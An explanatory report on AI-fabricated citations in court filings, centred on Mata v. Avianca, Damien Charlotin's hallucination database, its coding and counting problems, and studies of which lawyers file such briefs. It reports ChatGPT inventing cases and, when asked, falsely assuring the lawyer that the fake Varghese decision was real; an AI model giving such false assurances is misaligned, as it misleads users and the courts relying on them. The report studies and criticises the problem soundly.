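# AI-fabricated court filings as a record of deployment failures

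## How invented court cases reach a judge

Lawyers, and people who go to court without one, now use AI chatbots to research and write the documents they file. Sometimes a chatbot invents a court decision, with a plausible name, a date and quotations, and sometimes that decision reaches a judge. AI researchers use the word "hallucination" for false content that a model produces as if it were true. Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a public database of rulings about such filings, "AI Hallucination Cases". It held 2,334 rulings by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Courts are still rewriting their rules in response. From 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver will require filers to certify that a human checked every citation, according to Henderson (2026) in *10th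 Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, calls it the first federal case to address AI hallucinations in a legal filing. The case is unusually well documented because the judge put nearly everything on the record, including the lawyer's prompts.

### What a citation is for

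Courts in the United States and other common-law countries decide cases partly by following earlier ones. A higher court's decision binds the courts below it, and decisions from other courts can still persuade a judge. So lawyers back their legal claims with authorities, meaning cases, statutes or rules. When lawyers cite a case, they usually rely on its holding, the legal point that the court decided.

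The citation at the centre of *Mata* was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The names are the two sides, and "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. The decision starts on page 1339 of volume 925. The parentheses give the court, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. Some citations add a second page number for the exact passage. Decisions outside the printed volumes often carry a database number instead, such as 2019 WL 4639462 for the research service Westlaw.

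The citation gives the case's location, so anyone with access to the volumes or a legal database can check volume 925, page 1339, and see that *Varghese* isn't there. Judge P. Kevin Castel established in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of 22 June 2023 that the location belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court.

*Varghese* is a fabricated authority, meaning a case that does not exist. A misrepresented authority is a real case that does not say what the filer cites it for. It is harder to catch because the citation leads to a real case, and only reading the decision exposes the problem. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the research service Lexis uses three narrower categories: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, and a fictional quotation or holding attributed to a real case.

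### Who is supposed to check

The person who signs a court filing is the first check on it. Under Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a lawyer must sign every written paper submitted to the court, or the party must sign it if they have no lawyer (a pro se litigant). By presenting the paper, the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal contentions "are warranted by existing law" or by a non-frivolous argument for changing the law. The drafting committee's 1993 notes describe this as a requirement to "stop-and-think".

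What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. Under the committee's 1983 notes, a judge can consider how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another member of the bar. The duty also continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps pressing a point after learning that it has no merit can break the rule even if the original mistake was innocent. Rule 11 does not expressly require that cited cases exist. *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), a federal magistrate judge's note to the rules committee, proposes adding that requirement.

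A judge can enforce the rule with a sanction, a penalty such as a fine or payment of the other side's fees. If the opponent asks for one, the filer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can also act alone by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why they should not be punished. In the federal circuit that covers New York, a judge who acts alone must find that the filer acted in subjective bad faith, not just carelessly. Most of Castel's legal analysis in *Mata* addresses that requirement.

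Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to look up a citation, because finding a bad one helps their client. Law clerks, who do legal research for judges, usually read the cited sources later, when the judge prepares to rule. Neither group has vouched for the filing, and the UNC Law Library calls the extra work "burdensome" for court staff in particular.

### Why a language model produces a citation to nothing

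A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its training text contains huge numbers of legal citations, which follow a very regular format: two names separated by "v.", a number, an abbreviation, another number, a court, and a year. The model learns this pattern well, but unless it is connected to a search tool, it generates citations without checking whether the cases exist. If a prompt calls for a case on some narrow point and the model has not retained a real one, the most likely next words can still look like a case citation. Midwest Frontier AI, a small blog, attributes the problem in *Mata* to the lawyer thinking of ChatGPT as a very clever database, when in 2023 it was not a search engine.

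The *Mata* citations show how closely invented citations can imitate real ones. For eight of the invented federal citations, Castel named the real decision found at the cited volume and page. All eight citations gave the right year for that decision, and four gave the right court. Two of the eight look like splices of real cases. The real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is at 516 U.S. 217, in the Supreme Court's reports, and the invented one was at 516 F.3d 1237. The real *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, and the invented one was at 330 B.R. 466, in the bankruptcy reports. Both invented citations kept the real case's name and volume number but put it in the wrong set of reports. A system that has learned which names, numbers and years tend to appear together would be expected to make roughly this kind of error, though eight citations from one lawyer's chats can only suggest that explanation.

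Many legal research products now retrieve documents first and have the model write its answer from them, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. This should make invented cases rarer, since the model works from text that contains real citations. But the model still writes by prediction, and the search can return a decision on a related but different issue, or one that a later court overturned. Even when the search works, the model may present one side's losing argument as the court's holding. The filer then gets a correct citation to a real case with a false description of it. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in a 2025 article, cited by UNC Law Library, that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

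### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He filed the suit at issue in February 2022. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and in January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. Mata's side needed to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled," the two-year limit.

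Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, did the research. By his own account, he had practised only in state courts. He was not admitted to this federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. The firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its subscription to a cheaper service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

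Castel reproduced several of Schwartz's prompts. Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to "argue that" bankruptcy tolls the limitations period, and got a general discussion that cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced many invented ones. Every one of those prompts presupposed that supporting cases existed. There may not have been many, since the court later rejected the argument and held the claim out of time, according to Lexplug's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a study aid. Schwartz also asked for the decisions themselves. In a declaration printed by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, he recalled getting a "brief excerpt" each time, containing a case caption, legal analysis and further citations.

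LoDuca filed the ten-page *Affirmation in Opposition* (LoDuca, 2023) on 1 March 2023. Its bankruptcy argument relies on *Varghese*, which he quotes at length. The quotation includes a correct reference to the Bankruptcy Code's automatic stay, a real Supreme Court case (*Kaiser Steel*) that has nothing to do with that stay, a line attributed to another real Supreme Court case that does not contain it, and the invented *Zicherman*. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury, but he had read the document for style and had not looked at any of the cases.

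The airline's lawyers objected on 15 March in a five-page reply, telling the court that they could not locate most of the cases and listing seven by name. The detection lag, the time from the filing of a false citation to the first flag on the record, was therefore 14 days. Detection is probably slower across the system as a whole, because these lawyers were aviation specialists. Above the Law (2023), a legal news site, reported that Bart Banino, one of the airline's lawyers, said his firm could tell the cases were not real and suspected a chatbot.

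Withdrawing the filing then would have had few consequences. LoDuca forwarded the airline's reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, and testified that he thought ChatGPT must be finding the cases somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." The court ran its own search and also could not find cases the filing cited. On 11 April, 41 days after the filing, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of eight decisions or have the case dismissed, and the next day he added *Zicherman* to the list. LoDuca got a week's extension by writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away.

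On 25 April they submitted an affidavit, written by Schwartz and sworn to by LoDuca, with full or partial texts of every decision except *Zicherman*, which LoDuca said he could not find. ChatGPT had generated the excerpts from the fake decisions. *Varghese* named three real federal judges as its panel, one of them from the wrong circuit. It began as a wrongful-death claim over a George Scaria Varghese, became the complaint of an Anish Varghese who had missed a flight because of overbooking, and stopped without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the Eleventh Circuit's clerk's office confirmed that the decision was not authentic. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, also fake, confused the District of Columbia with Washington State and cited itself as precedent.

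Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023) followed on 4 May. Neither lawyer admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT until 25 May, 71 days after the airline's objection. Schwartz attached screenshots in which he had asked the chatbot whether *Varghese* was real and received a reply that it was. In his papers, he first implied that this exchange had misled him, and later that it had confirmed his suspicions.

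After a hearing on 8 June, Castel ruled on 22 June, 113 days after the filing. He found separately that each man had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but did not say so when he supplied the "copies". He also claimed that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, when it was essentially all of it. The lawyers cited an earlier New York case in which a judge spared an associate who had innocently relied on other people's false information. Castel answered that the associate had no reason for suspicion, whereas these lawyers had been told by their opponent and the court that the cases could not be found.

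Castel based his finding that Schwartz acted in bad faith on what Schwartz did after the airline objected. He reasoned that "poor and sloppy research" alone would have been unreasonable, but not bad faith. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. He did not order them to pay the airline's legal fees, because the airline had not asked for any, or to take training, because the firm had already arranged some.

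The invented cases kept reappearing after they were exposed. The lawyers whom Schwartz and the firm hired for the sanctions dispute accidentally listed three of them in their own brief's table of authorities, then caught and corrected the error. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an exhibit, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis still took in the fake opinion's full text and added links, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days, the two companies replaced the text with an image.

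### What makes an event an incident

An incident of this kind requires a model error, a missed check and a filing. Many people look up the cases ChatGPT invents for them and find nothing, so the error never reaches a court. A page number that a lawyer miscopies by hand doesn't count either, because no model was involved. In *Mata*, the model invented *Varghese* and other cases, LoDuca signed without reading them, and the filing came on 1 March.

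A false citation in a court filing counts as an incident whether or not anyone detects it. The opponent and the court check citations after the filing, so their checks affect only how long a false citation stands and whether anyone outside the filer's office learns of it. The *Mata* incident was complete two weeks before the airline objected, and it would still have counted if Avianca's lawyers had known too little about aviation to notice the false citations.

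## The public database of cases: what it records and leaves out

Each entry in Charlotin's database is one decision by a court or tribunal, so a false citation appears there only if a decision discusses it. The *Mata* brief has an entry because Castel ruled on it. If the two sides had settled in early March 2023, before the airline's lawyers objected, the brief would probably not have one.

### One researcher's list

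Charlotin started the database in April 2025. According to Robert, Charlotin was discussing the limits of language models in law when he realised that there was little data on hallucinations, so he collected some to find out whether they "were actually an issue". He had already built a database of nearly 200,000 legal citations for his doctorate at Cambridge.

Charlotin maintains the list himself and finds rulings through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. On the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, he invites readers to send him rulings he has missed. Some contributors visibly affect coverage. In a copy whose newest entry dates from 23 January 2026, he credits nine of the 50 most recent entries to one person, Jesse Schaefer, and all nine are American. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because American court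 information is easier to get. So the American share of the database, about two-thirds, can't be taken as the American share of AI-fabricated filings worldwide.

The database's maintainer was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). "It's really starting to feel a bit too much," he said then. His workload is also a weakness in the data, because if he searches less, the database will record fewer cases even if courts keep deciding them.

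He also sells a citation checker. PelAIkan, which he developed from the database, has a free tier of three documents a month and paid plans, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a short note on the website TinyApps. This gives him a commercial reason to make the problem look big, but he has played it down in public, telling Robert: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

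### What gets in

Charlotin gives the inclusion rule in a footnote. He starts with all documents in which a court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference, "whether established or merely alleged", then narrows these to decisions where the court "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

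A few entries fit even this rule only loosely. One, dated 29 May 2023, is an "Unknown case" in Manchester that the Law Society Gazette reported, and Charlotin notes that it is unclear whether any formal decision exists. Another comes from Brazil's top electoral court, which fined a lawyer in April 2023 for an unfounded request to intervene in a case. He had attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The entry is coded "Fabricated Exhibits or Submissions", but its summary describes no false authority or false fact.

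In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the judge warned the plaintiff in January 2026 but did not establish whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin writes that PelAIkan found at least two, and links to its report. He may well be right, but the evidence for that entry comes from the database maintainer's own product instead of a court, so anyone testing PelAIkan against the database should leave such entries out.

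### The *Mata* entry, field by field

The web page has ten columns. For *Mata*, nine of them read as follows, and the tenth holds links to checking reports.

| Field | Value in the *Mata* entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Mata v. Avianca, Inc | The two sides |
| Court / Jurisdiction | S.D.N.Y. (USA) | The federal trial court in Manhattan |
| Date | 22 June 2023 | The date of the ruling; LoDuca filed the brief on 1 March |
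| Party Using AI | Lawyer | A type of filer, with no name or firm |
| AI Tool | ChatGPT | The lawyers admitted using it |
| Nature of Hallucination | Fabricated Case Law (10); False Quotes Case Law (1); Misrepresented Case Law (7) | A category, a type of source and a number |
| Outcome / Sanction | Monetary Fine (Lawyers & Firm); Letters to Client/Judges | Free text |
| Monetary Penalty | 5000 USD | One sum for both lawyers and the firm |
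| Details | A summary of several paragraphs | Many other entries have none |

Anyone can download the list as a CSV file, which opens in a spreadsheet. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells access to US legal texts, says the file also records the area of law and whether the court imposed a professional sanction. The licence lets anyone reuse the data with attribution.

The database has no field for the date of the filing or for who noticed the error. A reader therefore can't work out from the *Mata* entry that detection took 14 days or that opposing counsel objected first. The summary mentions a challenge by "opposing counsel and the court", but a researcher who wants such facts for the whole database has to read the rulings one at a time.

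The numbers in parentheses can also differ from the summaries. The code for *Mata* gives ten fabricated cases, while the summary in the same row says "at least six" and names six. Both can be true, but the entry doesn't list the other four.

### Four kinds of error

Charlotin sorts errors into four categories: "Fabricated", "Misrepresented", "False Quotes" and "Outdated Advice". "False Quotes" covers words that a real source does not contain, and "Outdated Advice" covers law that no longer holds, such as an overturned decision. He also labels each source as case law, a statute or other legal norm, a scholarly work, or an exhibit or submission in the case itself.

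One entry can carry several labels. In *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, an Israeli case from May 2025, the judge found a quotation attributed to one of her earlier judgments, but she had never written those words. That earlier judgment did not deal with the legal question at issue. Charlotin recorded one false quotation and one misrepresented case. The entry for *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York case from July 2025, lists a single false quotation. According to Charlotin's summary, a lawyer whom the court had ordered to explain himself replied with an invented quotation from *Mata v. Avianca*.

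Misrepresentation of real authorities is also very common, although public discussion is mostly about invented cases. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of legal AI models, counted 2,203 matters in the database on 19 October 2026. In 933 of them (42%), a filer had cited a real authority for something it did not support. The categories overlap, so some of those filings also contained invented cases, as the *Mata* brief did. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a citation lookup misses the misrepresentations.

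AI tools invent facts as well as law. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over his brief in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. His client, Oscar Renee Sandoval, was serving a life sentence. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary" of the trial. The court found that his brief "contained false testimony from wholly fabricated witnesses". Some of that testimony apparently described the shooter as wearing dark pants and a white shirt.

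An appeal court works from the trial record instead of hearing the witnesses again, so invented testimony can distort a case as badly as an invented precedent. It is also harder for an outsider to spot, because citation checkers can't detect it and law libraries don't hold the transcript. Someone has to compare the brief with the trial record. In the database, this kind of error belongs under "Exhibits or Submissions".

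### How the count grew

The database passed 100 entries within weeks of its launch. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 entries from 12 countries. Charlotin had added more than 30 of the entries in May 2025. By the end of October the database had 486, including 324 from the United States, according to Cronkite News (2025), a student-run outlet in Arizona.

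| Date | Entries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| 28 October 2025 | 486 | Cronkite News |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 (1,492 US) | Vaquill |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

The list grew by about five entries a day between late December and early October, and by three or four a day after that. These rates measure how quickly Charlotin added entries, not how many rulings courts issued in those months.

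The difference matters because the Date field holds the date of the ruling, so a 2025 ruling that Charlotin finds in 2026 goes into the 2025 total. This happens often. On 29 December 2025 the database held 712 entries. Of the 2,203 that Demir counted the following October, 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 were from earlier years. Courts can't have issued many of the 227 additional rulings in the last days of December, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older rulings during 2026, raising the total for earlier years by nearly a third.

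The most recent figures therefore need some caution. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. The four figures seem to count cases by ruling date, because they add up to 1,390, while Charlotin had added more than 1,600 entries since late December. If cases found late raise the third-quarter figure by the same proportion as they raised the figures for the years before 2026, it would end up near 500, and the decline so far would mostly reflect cases not yet in the database.

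The fall in the fourth quarter is harder to dismiss. Late finds would have to more than double its daily pace to match the first quarter's. But the newest weeks are always the least complete, and Charlotin's fatigue could produce the same curve. Rulings also lag filings. Castel issued his sanctions order 113 days after the *Mata* filing, so some autumn 2026 rulings concern briefs from the summer or earlier. The size of the fall probably won't be clear until well into 2027.

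### How clean the data is

The best outside check comes from Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford. Her paper *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* starts from a download of 9 October 2025, with 117 US entries tagged as involving lawyers, paralegals or federal defenders. She read the court orders behind them and removed three entries, because two involved people without a lawyer and one was a duplicate. An error rate under 3% is quite good for a list that one person compiles in his spare time. But her check could not find lawyers whom Charlotin had misfiled as pro se litigants, because they were not in her sample. The download was also soon out of date, as Charlotin had added three cases and updated two others by the following Monday.

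The codes for the number of errors are much less reliable. For *Bandla v. Solicitors Regulation Authority*, a British case, the code lists two fabricated cases, but Charlotin's summary in the same row describes at least 27 cases that the regulator could not locate. An Illinois entry, *In re Boy*, has nine in the code and eight in the summary, and *Mendez* has one in the code and "at least two" in the summary. Automated tagging might explain some of these differences, though the rows don't show how he coded them. It is reasonable to count entries, but not to add up the numbers in parentheses to get a total of fake citations.

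Some older entries have free-text labels such as "Fictitious authorities" or "Nonexistent cases" instead of the coded categories, so a filter for "Fabricated" and "Case Law" can miss them. The party field can hold two values, such as "Lawyer; Judge", so Vaquill had to search for the word "lawyer" within it to get a usable count. One row had no date.

The money column combines different kinds of amounts. For *Bandla* it holds the other side's legal costs, and for *In re Boy* a $1,000 sanction plus nearly $7,000 in fees that the lawyer had to give up. In *Smith v. Gamble*, an Ohio case, the court had granted sanctions but not yet set the amount, and Charlotin entered "1 USD" as a placeholder. A simple average of the column would count that dollar as a fine.

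An entry also does not always correspond to one order. Some disputes have numbered entries for separate rulings, such as *Coomer v. Lindell (1)*. But the single entry for *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a set of Florida cases, covers an order to show cause, the sanctions and a later dispute over fees. The total is therefore best read as a rough count of court matters.

#### Whether AI was involved at all

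The evidence that anyone used AI is indirect in most entries. Of the 50 newest entries in the January 2026 copy, 44 have "Implied" in the tool field, and only three name a product. "Unidentified" seems to be mainly for cases where AI use is clearer but the tool is unknown. Sometimes the judge infers AI use, as in *Fox v. Assum*, an Israeli case in which the court could not see how such an error occurs "except through the use of artificial intelligence". In *Newbern v. Desoto County School District*, a Mississippi case, Charlotin argues in the summary that the structure and detail of the invented cases suggest AI. Bandla denied using AI and claimed that he had relied on Google searches.

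Inferring AI use from an invented case is usually sound, because it is hard to invent a complete, plausible case by accident. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found a made-up citation in a 2009 case, but describe such fabrications as rare before language models.

Lawyers also misquoted and misread plenty of cases without AI. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the same Princeton researchers, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, ran checking software on appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021 and found more than ten citation typos that the lawyers had missed. One lawyer had written volume 216 instead of volume 276. Another brief quoted "jurisdiction over" where the source had "jurisdiction of". An entry marked "Implied" that lists only a false quotation or a misrepresented case is therefore weaker evidence of an AI failure than an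 entry like *Mata*, and a careful user of the data would count such entries separately.

#### Warnings beside sanctions

The database includes cases in which the court punished no one. In the same 50 entries from January 2026, the outcome is just "Warning" in 20 and blank in nine. Four are orders to show cause, which come before any decision on punishment. Only three list a sum of money. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge refused to impose sanctions because the lawyer had relied in good faith on a citation from Bloomberg Law, a research service.

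Readers often misread the database's total. Vaquill disputes the claim that it shows 2,184 sanctions against lawyers worldwide. The total includes warnings and many filers who aren't lawyers. The Decoder made part of this mistake when it attributed all 129 early cases to lawyers. The database's entries for May 2025 alone include more than a dozen from people without a lawyer.

The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, also cited the database in *Fletcher v. Experian* as evidence that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The judges used only the figure for American lawyers, 239 at the time, which avoids the confusion about who filed but still counts warnings together with punishments.

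### Other counts

Several other groups keep their own counts, but not all are independent. Liu and colleagues at Princeton identified more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations, but they merged their own cases with Charlotin's data, so their count isn't an independent check on his.

Their error categories are finer than Charlotin's, however. They separate a citation that leads nowhere from one that leads to a different case than the one named, and they add a category for a wrong page number within the right case. The first distinction can be blurry, as with *Varghese*, whose citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*. Charlotin's broader "Fabricated" category avoids that problem but treats a complete invention and a garbled reference to a real case alike.

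*More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), based on Bloomberg Law's own analysis of court opinions and orders, found a sevenfold increase during 2025 in cases where courts caught lawyers or pro se litigants misusing AI. Charlotin's data also show an increase. His database held 712 decisions in December 2025, and courts had issued about 90% of them that year, according to Bloomberg Government. The two analyses may use different definitions and periods, so they agree only on the direction and rough scale of the increase.

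Westlaw and Lexis, the two big legal publishers, attach a notice to decisions that discuss or cite suspected AI hallucinations. UNC Law Library counted those notices on 5 June 2026 and compared them with the roughly 1,060 US entries in Charlotin's database at the start of that month.

| Source | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database, US entries | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
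| Lexis notices | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw notices | 645 | 152 | 797 |

Both publishers' federal counts are at least 90% of Charlotin's. For state courts, Lexis has less than two-thirds of his number and Westlaw less than half. The larger state gap fits with state rulings being harder to collect. The counts also suggest that one researcher with a network of tipsters did at least as well as two large companies. But nobody seems to have matched the three lists against each other, and each may contain rulings that the others lack.

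The notices also have a slightly different scope because they warn readers about the citations printed in a decision. A ruling that only discusses someone else's fake case could therefore get one. Westlaw's text describes the citations as "likely generated by AI tools", while the newer Lexis text calls them "unverifiable" and does not state a cause. Neither notice gives the type of filer or the penalty, so they are more useful to lawyers avoiding fake cases than to researchers studying them.

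The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a British tracker with a looser rule for inclusion. He lists suspected and disputed cases alongside confirmed ones, and warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI. He also counts "research entries", which may not be unique judgments. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) announced the hundredth entry on 28 October 2026. Lee knew of two or three British cases when he began writing about them in February 2025, and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. Adding his hundred entries to Charlotin's total would count some cases twice and mix suspicions with findings.

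## Who filed the false citations and which AI tools they used

Most of the American entries in Charlotin's database are for filings by people without a lawyer. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 US entries for these pro se litigants and 587 that involved a lawyer. One entry is in both groups, and about 20 are in neither because the filer was, for example, an expert witness or a prosecutor.

Vaquill took these figures from the database's CSV file. It sells legal data, so it stands to gain when lawyers worry about AI research, but an outside count closely matches its own. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), an article for Maryland's bar association, gives 208 lawyer entries for 2025, compared with Vaquill's 207. Langham counted in July and Vaquill in October, so Charlotin seems to have nearly finished adding 2025 rulings involving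 lawyers by the summer.

The split between pro se litigants and lawyers has hardly changed. Pro se litigants accounted for 58% in October 2025, by Pfefferkorn's counts, and 60% a year later, by Vaquill's. Meanwhile, lawyer entries rose from 14 for 2024 to 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to mid-October. If lawyers had become much more or much less careful than the general public, the split should have shifted. The growth probably has a cause that affects both groups, such as the spread of chatbots or the hours Charlotin spends searching.

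None of this shows that people without lawyers are more likely to file false citations. To show that, we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each group makes, and nobody has those numbers. Pfefferkorn points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so it's no surprise that people who represent themselves turn to free or cheap AI tools. That explanation is plausible, but we can't test it with a list of failures.

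### Pfefferkorn's 114 lawyer cases

Pfefferkorn's October 2025 study is still the best evidence about the lawyers because she checked the court orders. Her checks reduced the 117 US lawyer cases in her download to 114, with rulings from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. She excluded entries tagged as experts, so she missed some prominent disputes, including *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit against the maker of the chatbot Claude.

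For each case she read the order to find out which side had filed the false material, which lawyer was responsible and where that lawyer worked. If the order left any of this out, she checked the court's docket.

Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the false citations in 64 cases (56%) and defendants' lawyers in 35 (31%). The other 15 cases fit neither group, mostly because they were bankruptcy, family, probate or tax matters. One was a disciplinary proceeding in which the accused lawyer allegedly submitted AI hallucinations in his own defence.

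The plaintiff figure is easier to interpret than most numbers from the database because every ordinary lawsuit has both a plaintiff and a defendant. Chance alone can't easily explain a split of 64 to 35. But small firms probably represent more of the people who sue, and bigger firms probably represent more of the companies that defend, so the split may partly reflect the firm-size pattern she found.

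Pfefferkorn found firm sizes on the firms' websites or in published sources such as the directory of NALP, an association for legal employers. Some cases involved more than one firm, for instance when local lawyers filed a brief that another firm had drafted. She counted each firm unless the court had faulted only one, for a total of 129 firms.

| Size of firm | Number in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
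| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 700 | 5 | 3.9% |
| 701 to 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

She sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, typically because the firm had no website and a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith". A wrong guess would usually move a firm between the top two rows, so it hardly affects her main result that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small.

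Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, appeared in more than one case. Four had two cases each, and the fifth, a family-court lawyer, had four within 30 days. Together they account for roughly a tenth of the sample. Some had presumably already been caught when they filed again, but the family-court lawyer's cases were so close together that the later filings could easily predate the first ruling.

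Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small firm using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. Her data support each part of that description separately but support the combination much less well. She could identify ChatGPT in only 18 of the 114 cases, so at most 16% of her sample is known to fit the whole description.

### Whether small firms are overrepresented

Above the Law's *Stat of the Week* (2015) cites American Bar Association data in which 95% of American law firms have 20 lawyers or fewer. By that measure, small firms are slightly underrepresented in Pfefferkorn's sample, where they make up 90%.

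Counting lawyers instead of firms gives a different answer. The post also states that 95% of lawyers in private practice work at firms of that size, which seems to confuse lawyers with firms. Good national figures for lawyers are hard to find, but the State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* reports that 21% of the state's active lawyers practise alone and 37% work in law firms. Of those in firms, 42% are at firms with two to ten lawyers and 21% are at firms with 11 to 50.

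Among Californian lawyers who practise alone or in firms, 63% are solo or in a firm of up to ten, and 76% are solo or in a firm of up to 50. The share below Pfefferkorn's cutoff of 25 lawyers must lie between those figures. Leaving out the two government offices, 91% of the firms in her sample were below that cutoff. If the rest of the country resembles California, this rough comparison suggests that solo and small-firm lawyers are moderately overrepresented, and that lawyers at bigger firms appear about a quarter to a third as often as their numbers would predict.

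Even that comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Many lawyers at big firms work on mergers and contracts and never file a brief. Those who go to court often work in teams, so ten of them may produce one filing where ten solo lawyers would produce ten. The right comparison would use the number of AI-assisted briefs from firms of each size, which neither Pfefferkorn nor Charlotin has.

Vaquill's newer count doesn't include firm size because the database has no field for it. To update the firm-size breakdown, someone would have to repeat Pfefferkorn's work on about five times as many cases.

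### Large firms

Pfefferkorn's sample included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan. In a federal case in California, lawyers from K&L Gates and the smaller firm Ellis George wrote a brief that contained numerous hallucinated citations. According to LawNext's *AI Hallucinations Strike Again* (2025), the lawyers had used Google Gemini and two products made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision.

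No firm in the sample had between 701 and 1,000 lawyers, but Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, has more than 900 and has also filed inaccurate citations. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reported that the firm's emergency motion of 9 April 2026 in the Manhattan bankruptcy court contained several of them and misquoted the Bankruptcy Code. The firm was acting in the wind-down of Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented other parties in the case, found the errors.

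Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge in a letter dated 18 April. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads its restructuring group, wrote that the firm had comprehensive AI policies and training but that its lawyers had not followed the policies. A second review had also missed the false citations. He didn't name the AI tool, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

In *Mata*, the firm had no Westlaw or Lexis subscription and the lawyer thought ChatGPT was a search engine. Neither excuse was available in this case. The firm had the money, written rules and an extra reviewer, but the false citations still reached the court. One case can't establish how often that happens at such firms, and a firm that quickly apologises and corrects its filing may never appear in the database.

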